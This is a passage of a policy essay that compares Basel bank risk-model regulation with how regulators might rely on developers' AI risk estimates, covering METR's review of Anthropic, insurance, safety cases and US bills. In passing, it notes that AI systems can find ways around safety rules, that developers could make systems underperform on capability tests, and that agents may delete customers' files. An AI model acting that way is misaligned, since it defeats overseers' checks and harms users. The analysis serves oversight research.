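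Anthropic's reason is serious. If the details would help rivals go faster, publishing them could worsen the problem that METR was measuring. But that is only an argument against publication, which Byrne's second request doesn't involve. Banks' models also contained commercial secrets, and supervisors read them without publishing them. A public that relies on a supervisor still can't check the supervisor's conclusions, as the Basel Committee's unexplained case against the AMA showed, but someone with no stake in the answer has seen the evidence.

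METR needed Anthropic's consent for access, and the terms varied between reviews. The October review in the table is Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The last is METR's (2026) summary of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.2.

| Published in 2026 | What METR worked from | Anthropic's power over the text |
|---|---|---|
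| 20 October | The internal version of the August risk report | Could veto or redact; made no redactions |
| 5 November, broader study | Internal data and about 15 staff interviews | Could redact non-public information; removed most of the key evidence |
| 9 November | Access to the model and some company information | Could review and edit METR's draft, which METR then approved |

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment for the broader study, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Midway through the study, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR also noted that it could lose access to companies in future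 if it criticised redactions. Its willingness to criticise them anyway is reassuring about METR, but a regulator shouldn't depend on reviewers taking that risk.

### What would keep the estimates honest?

Outside modellers would have no direct incentive to underestimate risk, provided that the developer neither chooses nor pays them. SaferAI already models cyber risk from outside, using benchmarks that anyone can run. Banks never had outside modellers under the AMA. However, outsiders without access to unreleased models will be producing out-of-date risk estimates. If a developer builds the risk model itself, a regulator can at least require it to register the method before it sees the result, or to hand over every version it ran. Either rule would stop a developer from running five versions and submitting only the lowest estimate.

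Banks had independent validation under the AMA, and their loan models also needed a supervisor's approval. Behn and colleagues found understated risk in models that had passed such checks. Validation can catch a wrong formula or a missing loss, but it works badly when several assumptions are defensible and the firm has picked the one that helps it. People reviewing a developer's estimates of AI risk would constantly face this problem.

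Evaluators inside laboratories could see the choices as people made them. American supervisors have long stationed examiners at the largest banks. The nearest equivalent in AI is METR's stay at Anthropic, which took two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks for one question at one company. They finished more than three months after the date of the models in the August report. Permanent evaluators would be quicker because they would already know the company, though they could grow too close to it. They would need a right to see documents, and the company shouldn't be able to withdraw that right halfway through. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) supports a blunter method, a subpoena from Congress for the full report.

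Jackson and colleagues recommend tiered disclosure along with independent evaluation. A regulator could read everything, other vetted reviewers could read most of it, and the public could read the conclusions and a description of what was left out. Bank supervision had roughly the first and last levels. The middle level matters more for AI than it did for banks, because few regulators employ enough people who can interpret a developer's training data without outside help.

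Companies, as well as their employees, also need protection when they disclose honestly. US law protects bank staff who report violations to a regulator, and California's SB 53 gives some AI workers similar protection. But banks had little protection under the one-way rule, because an unflattering scenario could only raise their capital requirements. Anthropic faced a similar disadvantage when it gave METR access and then met criticism and a parliamentary demand over the redactions. A developer that had refused access would have had no redactions to defend. Regulators can reduce this disadvantage by requiring the same access from every developer, and by letting good evidence about safeguards lower a risk estimate as readily as bad evidence raises it.

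The remaining option is to penalize misstatement, as supervisors did with banks' trading models. A bank's capital charge was normally three times its model's risk figure, and supervisors raised the multiplier in steps to as much as four if losses exceeded the model's daily figure too often. Suppose a bank's model gives half the true risk. Even at the maximum multiplier, its charge is 4 × 0.5, or twice the true risk figure, while a bank that reports the true figure has a charge of three times that figure. Unless the supervisor rejects the model, understating the risk still lowers the charge. Using data on banks' revisions of their risk models, *Banks' Next Top Model* (Sizova, 2022) found that the actual penalties gave only weak incentives to improve the models and did not deter misreporting.

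For AI, the fine would have to be large because detection is unlikely. If a developer gains $300 million by releasing a model three months early, and there is a 10% chance that anyone discovers it misstated the risk, the fine must exceed $3 billion to remove the expected gain. If an honest developer estimates the chance of a catastrophe at one in 10,000 a year and a dishonest one reports one in a million, whether a catastrophe occurs will almost never show which developer was lying. A regulator that relied on such events could also punish an honest developer that was unlucky.

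A penalty works better if it is based on what the developer knew when it filed the estimate. A regulator can check whether the developer left out a test result, or told the public less about its doubts than it told its own managers. METR found the gap in Anthropic's August report without waiting for a disaster, because it could compare the private version with the public one.

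## On what terms could regulators rely on AI risk models?

When the Basel Committee abolished internal models for operational risk in December 2017, it kept them for credit risk in the same package, with restrictions. It also kept them for market risk, under rules that it published in 2016 and revised in 2019.

The Basel Committee's *Finalising Basel III* (2017), a summary of the package, gives two reasons for the restrictions. Banks have an incentive to report low figures, and nobody can reliably model some assets, such as loans to borrowers that almost never default. It also says that capital for operational risk had not covered some banks' losses, and that internal models had trouble predicting the sources of those losses, such as fines for misconduct. That explanation is closer to the statisticians' objection than anything in the Committee's two 2016 statements.

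### Terms for loans

A credit model estimates the chance that a borrower defaults within a year and, in its advanced form, how much of the loan the bank would then lose. The Basel Committee's consultation paper *Reducing variation in credit risk-weighted assets* (2016) proposed banning models wherever banks couldn't estimate these figures reliably enough. According to Banking Day's *Basel Committee to limit use of IRB*, the ban would cover loans to financial institutions, loans to large companies, and shareholdings.

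The French Banking Federation replied that the Committee was assuming what it had to prove. It said banks had only started using these models for capital when the financial crisis began, so the models could hardly have caused the unreliable figures. The IIF, an international bank lobby, argued more convincingly that although a shortage of past defaults makes an estimate imprecise, it is also evidence of low risk.

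The Committee compromised:

| Type of asset | What a bank may still estimate |
|---|---|
| Loans to households and smaller companies | Chance of default and size of loss |
| Loans to companies in groups with revenue above €500 million | Chance of default |
| Loans to banks and other financial institutions | Chance of default |
| Shareholdings | Nothing |

Small companies default often enough for a bank to check its model against the results. If a bank has 10,000 loans to small companies and puts the chance of default at 1% a year, it expects about 100 defaults a year. If it sees 200 year after year, the estimate is too low.

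Where banks still supply the inputs, the rules set minimums. The Basel Committee's *IRB approach* requires a default probability of at least 0.05% for every company and a loss of at least 25% on an unsecured company loan. These minimums matter most where defaults are rare. If none of 200 large companies defaults in ten years, their default probability could still be as high as 0.15% a year, at the usual 95% confidence level. A bank that claimed 0.01% would be going far beyond that evidence. Under the assumptions used earlier for the €100 million loan, that claim would cut the capital requirement to about €0.6 million, but the 0.05% minimum raises it to €1.6 million.

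A minimum of 0.05% does not stop a bank from reporting 1% for a borrower whose true chance of default is 2%. The Basel Committee partly addressed such underestimates with a floor on the total. Its *Governors and Heads of Supervision finalise Basel III reforms* announced that risk-weighted assets calculated with models could not fall below 72.5% of the figure from the standard formulas. If the formulas give a bank €100 billion and its models give €60 billion, the bank must use €72.5 billion, so at the 8% minimum it needs €5.8 billion of capital instead of €4.8 billion. At the floor, the bank gains nothing by lowering its estimates further. Banks must also disclose the standard figure, so outsiders can see how much capital the models save.

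### Terms for trading desks

Trading models face stricter tests because their predictions can be checked every day. Supervisors now approve them one trading desk at a time, and each desk's model has to keep passing two tests.

The first is a backtest over the past 250 trading days. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* requires a desk to switch to the standard formula if its losses exceed the model's 99% figure on more than 12 days, or its 97.5% figure on more than 30. If the model were correct, losses would be expected to exceed the 99% figure on two or three days. If they exceeded it ten times as often as they should, the desk would have a more than 99% chance of failing the test within a year. With an error of that size in its operational-risk model, a bank had a 90% chance of going a decade without losses above the model's figure.

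The second test compares two calculations of the desk's daily profit. One comes from the risk model. The other comes from revaluing the previous day's positions at today's prices, using the systems that the bank uses to report its profits. If the correlation between their rankings of the 250 days is below 0.7, or their distributions differ too much, the desk can no longer use its model. If the correlation is between 0.7 and 0.8, the desk keeps the model but pays a surcharge. This test can catch a model that misses much of what moves the desk's profits and passes the backtest only because its risk estimates are too high.

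Banks also aren't allowed to model a price they rarely observe. The Basel Committee's *Explanatory note on the minimum capital requirements for market risk* (2019) requires at least four real observations in a 90-day period, or 100 in the past year. If a price fails both tests, the bank takes it out of the main model and sets capital for it with a stress test. An earlier version of the rule allowed no gap longer than 30 days between observations. The Committee relaxed it after finding that it excluded some prices banks could reasonably model, such as those of agricultural commodities with long quiet periods.

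Whether supervisors can withdraw a bad model also depends on the formula that replaces it. Before these reforms, withdrawal was hard because the standard formula for market risk was so crude that switching to it could suddenly raise a large trading bank's capital requirement. The Committee responded by making the formula more sensitive to risk and by requiring separate approval for each trading desk, so that one desk could lose approval without disrupting the whole bank.

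These terms are still under negotiation in the United States. Isda, a derivatives trade body, estimates that American regulators have cut the effect of the new modelling rules on capital by 59% (Bautzer, 2026, *US regulators cut FRTB’s IMA capital hit by 59%, Isda finds*).

### Where operational-risk models survived

Banks kept their operational-risk models. *Op risk modelling to survive move to SMA*, written when the Committee proposed to abolish the AMA, predicted that banks would redeploy them for supervisory review under Pillar 2. ORX (2024) reports that many banks also see an opportunity to adapt them for everyday risk management.

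A manager can ask an easier question than the regulator did, such as how large a once-in-ten-years loss would be. For the earlier example bank, with ten lognormal losses a year, a loss of €55 million or more happens about that often. With 100 recorded losses, the bank can estimate the once-in-ten-years figure to within a factor of about 2.6 in either direction, compared with four for the one-in-1,000-year figure. It can also find out within a decade or two whether the estimate was badly wrong. The estimate can be much rougher if the manager only needs to choose between spending money on fraud checks and on backup computers.

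### How do AI risks compare?

The models that regulators kept in the capital rules had frequent outcomes to check against, a measurable exposure, and a fallback for when the model failed. AI risk models differ widely on these points, depending on the kind of harm.

| | Trading desk | Cyber misuse | Biological misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | 250 a year | Many attacks, but little record of AI's role | None on the scale people fear | Minor incidents |
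| Exposure | A list of positions | Potential victims, but not attackers | Very hard to measure | Tasks, tools and access |
| Fallback | Standard formula | Restricted access | Restricted access | Less access and autonomy, if the limits hold |

Ordinary cybercrime is the most promising area for risk models. Attacks are frequent enough to count, and police or insurers could ask victims for evidence that the attackers used AI. The number of attackers is harder to determine, so SaferAI made a rough guess at the number of ransomware groups. Models of cyber misuse might one day resemble credit models for small companies, but they are still well short of that.

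Regulators have the least reason to rely on models of biological misuse. Laboratory trials can measure how much AI helps with particular steps, but nobody can count the people who would start an epidemic if they could. The IIF's argument that few past losses suggest a low risk is also weak for biological misuse. A bank that has lent to large companies for decades has evidence about companies much like its current borrowers, whereas a few years without an AI-assisted epidemic provide little evidence about next year's systems.

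Exposure to loss of control is fairly easy to measure. A developer can record how many tasks its agents carry out, which computers they can reach and what they may do without approval. But Touzet and colleagues point out that nobody can test a catastrophic loss of control directly, and that it is very hard to say which observable behaviour indicates how likely one is. They also note that AI systems can find ways around safety rules. So if a risk model fails and the fallback is to limit an agent's access, whether that limit works still depends partly on the behaviour the model was supposed to predict.

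*AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (AI Frontiers, 2025) recommends finance as a source of lessons because market risks, like AI risks, change quickly. The comparison is fair in that respect, but traders can check their models against a new result every day, and there are no such results for catastrophic AI risks.

### Using the same terms for AI

A regulator could still borrow some of the Basel terms. The simplest would be to approve a risk model for one kind of harm at a time, as supervisors approve trading desks. A model that had predicted ransomware well for several years could then count as evidence about the risk of ransomware, but not of biological weapons.

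Regulators could adapt the rule about rarely observed prices to cover unmeasured steps in AI risk models. In the invented ransomware example, expected harm with AI was $164 million a year, and the third stage of the attack succeeded 25% of the time. If nobody had measured that stage, a regulator could require the developer to assume that it always succeeds, which would raise the estimate to $656 million. The developer could lower the estimate again by paying for an uplift trial, so the rule would give it a reason to measure the stage rather than assume a low success rate.

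Regulators could usefully set a minimum for the probability that a developer's model assigns to attackers getting past its safeguards. In the example, expected harm was $27 million without AI. If the developer claimed that attackers had only a 1% chance of success, the estimate would rise by little more than $1 million. With a 10% minimum, it would rise to $41 million. Someone would have to choose the minimum, and could start from records of how often testers have defeated safeguards.

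The second trading test also has a rough equivalent. A regulator could compare a model's predictions for each stage of an attack, not just for the total damage, with what trials and investigations find. A model might predict the right number of successful attacks while overestimating how easily criminals get in and underestimating how well they avoid detection. It would then be wrong about which safeguard to buy.

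The 72.5% floor is the hardest term to borrow, because it needs a standard formula to provide the other figure.

### Could AI have a standard formula?

The formula that replaced the AMA starts from a measure of a bank's business and, in some countries, adjusts it for past losses. For AI, the obvious measures of exposure are computing power, revenue and users.

Computing power is relatively easy to audit, but developers keep learning to get more capability from the same amount. A fixed charge per unit would therefore increasingly understate the risk. It would also be the same for a well-protected system as for an unprotected one.

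Revenue is the measure closest to the one Basel uses. At the Basel rates, a developer with €10 billion of revenue would need €1.47 billion of capital if the regulator ignored past losses. A developer that let anyone download its model for free might need almost none, even though it could not later take the model back from criminals. The number of users could also understate the risk, since a few dangerous users matter more than millions of harmless ones.

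A formula could combine several measures with the results of capability tests, but the regulator would have to decide how much weight to give each. The Basel Committee had usable loss data from 121 banks when it set out to calibrate its formula, whereas an AI regulator would have to choose the weights largely by judgement. That may be acceptable for setting a tax or a deposit, but the result would not measure risk well enough to serve as a check on developers' own models.

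Capital is also a weaker remedy for AI than for banks, because it pays for losses without preventing them. If an AI system caused $100 billion of damage and its developer had $20 billion of capital, that capital would cover at most a fifth of the victims' losses, and no payment would reverse a harm such as an epidemic. A capital charge that fell as a developer became safer could encourage prevention, but setting it would require a reliable measure of safety, which is the same problem regulators face with risk models.

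### Would compulsory insurance help?

Compulsory insurance would bring in an outside modeller, the insurer, that loses money when it underestimates the risk. The insurer could also refuse cover until a developer improved its safeguards. But Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) say the central difficulty is the lack of past losses on which to base premiums.

They look to American terrorism insurance, which seemed unviable after the attacks of September 2001. In 2002 Congress created a programme that requires certain insurers to offer cover. The insurers pay the first part of the claims, and above a threshold the federal government pays most of the rest. In many cases the government must then recover the money through surcharges on later premiums.

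Under the programme, the Treasury also sends insurers a yearly questionnaire that describes an attack in detail, and insurers estimate what they would have to pay. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crashed a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while a cyberattack disabled a large cloud provider. All but small insurers have had to answer since 2017, and at least 90% respond. The whole programme costs the government $4 million to $7 million a year. Carpenter and colleagues want a similar exercise for AI catastrophes.

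This exercise would be cheap and useful. Every insurer would get the same scenario, so the Treasury could compare their answers. Bank supervisors couldn't do this because each bank used its own scenarios. The insurers also know which buildings and businesses they cover. But the exercise assumes the event has happened and estimates only the damage. Without an estimate of how often such events occur, it can't give the expected harm or show whether a system is too dangerous to release.

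Carpenter and colleagues expect underwriters to give less weight to the least plausible catastrophes. That seems doubtful when the Treasury has already chosen the scenario and nobody has to estimate its probability. They also acknowledge that an AI catastrophe could be global and trigger other catastrophes, which would make even the damage hard to estimate.

A government guarantee would make insurance available, but premiums would reflect less of the risk. Suppose a $100 billion disaster happens once in 1,000 years, and the government pays everything above $10 billion. The damage averages $100 million a year, but the insurer's cost averages only $10 million. The premium therefore leaves out nine-tenths of the harm, and the developer has correspondingly less reason to prevent it. If the true frequency is once in 300 years, the insurer's average cost rises to $33 million a year, but the insurer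 has no record from which to work out which price to charge.

Insurance therefore suits the smaller and more frequent harms, such as an agent deleting a customer's files. Claims for these harms would gradually build the loss record that AI risk modellers lack.

### Fixed safety requirements

Other industries often decide whether something is safe enough without relying on its estimated probability of failure. Touzet and colleagues compare five of them. The operator of a nuclear plant must show that the plant could withstand a set list of severe accidents, such as a broken coolant pipe combined with the failure of a safety system, however unlikely those accidents are. The industry also estimates the probability of thousands of other accident sequences. It took those estimates more seriously after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, when equipment failures and human errors combined in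 ways the list had not captured well.

They see the opposite balance in finance, where banks mostly estimate probabilities and regulators add stress tests with fixed scenarios as a backstop. The US Navy relies least on probabilities. Its SUBSAFE programme, which certifies that submarines can stay watertight and recover from flooding, accepts only verifiable evidence, so it excludes probabilistic estimates from certification. Engineers still use these estimates to study new hazards, such as fires in lithium-ion batteries.

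Touzet and colleagues conclude that AI needs both approaches. But they describe the loss-distribution approach in finance without mentioning that the Basel Committee had withdrawn it from the capital rules. The withdrawal makes operational risk look much more like the submarine programme. Nobody could verify the probabilities, so regulators stopped basing capital requirements on them, though firms went on using them to manage their risks.

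They also argue that the probability of the most severe harms must be zero, and that developers should have to prove it. Even nuclear operators prove only that a plant can survive a specified list of accidents. Touzet and colleagues accept that no current AI system could meet the zero-probability standard, because developers can't list everything a general-purpose system might do, and they call for research into systems with provable properties.

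Regulators could impose more modest requirements now. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. A regulator could require such a limit and check it by timing a halt. A risk model could help decide which requirements to impose first, since that only requires ranking the safeguards.

### Thresholds and safety cases

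A regulator could use a risk model once, to set a capability threshold, and apply that threshold to every developer. Developers could not then choose a favourable risk model, although they could still make their AI systems underperform on the capability test. The Basel Committee used its own loss model in much the same way, but an AI threshold would need to be revised more often than the Basel formula has been.

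A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI now writes them, and requires a review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release. The argument can include evidence that can't be expressed as a probability, such as a demonstration that a system can't reach the internet.

But the developer writes the argument, so it has the same incentive banks had. Confidence also falls as claims accumulate. If a case depends on ten independent claims and the developer is 99% sure of each, it should be only 90% sure that all ten are true. To be 99.9% sure of the whole case, it would need to be 99.99% sure of every claim. Touzet and colleagues add that a safety case doesn't try to cover every route to harm. They want risk models to be used to list the routes the argument has to address and to estimate how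 likely particular steps are.

### Government evaluation

By 4 December 2026 members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI. None is law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in other ways:

- The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
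- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.
- The FRONTIER Act, as revised, sets no binding federal safety standards.

An approval rule requires the regulator to decide how much risk is too much. The developer's own estimate would be a poor basis for that decision, for the same reasons that banks' own estimates were. Government evaluators could instead run the same tests on every system and put the results into one risk model, chosen in advance. That would remove most of the developer's influence on the estimate, as well as the differences between modelling teams. Even if the model had the same error for every system, it could show that one system was much more dangerous than another, or that a new version was much more dangerous than the last. The liability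 in the SAFE AI Act would also help, because court cases would produce public records of harm.

### A legal limit on risk

The five ways of making decisions ask different things of a risk model:

| Basis for the decision | Part that a risk model could play | What it would have to get right |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed requirements | Choosing which safeguards to require | The ranking |
| Capability thresholds | Setting the threshold | The rough harm at each level |
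| Safety cases | Finding routes to harm and supporting some claims | Particular steps |
| Government evaluation | Comparing systems | The differences between systems |
| Legal limit | Deciding whether a developer may release a system | The total risk |

Only the legal limit gives the estimate the role it had under the AMA. Such a limit would be easiest to defend for common cyberattacks, and even then only after a risk model had predicted the number of attacks reasonably well for several years. The regulator would also need a tolerable fallback if it rejected the risk model, such as allowing the AI's release only to vetted customers. If the only alternative were a complete ban, the regulator might hesitate to reject a bad risk model, as bank supervisors did when the standard formula was too harsh.

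A limit on the chance of an incident above $1 billion is easier to assess than a limit on expected harm, but it treats a $1 billion incident and a $100 billion one alike. Banks' market-risk rules had the same defect. They based capital on the loss a bank would be expected to exceed 1% of the time. The Basel Committee says this encouraged banks to hold positions that were safe in normal times but disastrous in rare ones, and it replaced that figure with the average of the worst 2.5% of losses. An AI regulator couldn't estimate such an average for catastrophes, but it could set separate limits on the chance of exceeding $1 billion, $10 billion and $100 billion, each stricter than the last. For the $100 billion limit, a developer would probably have to rely on fixed requirements and a safety case, because no record of past incidents could support an estimate of the chance.
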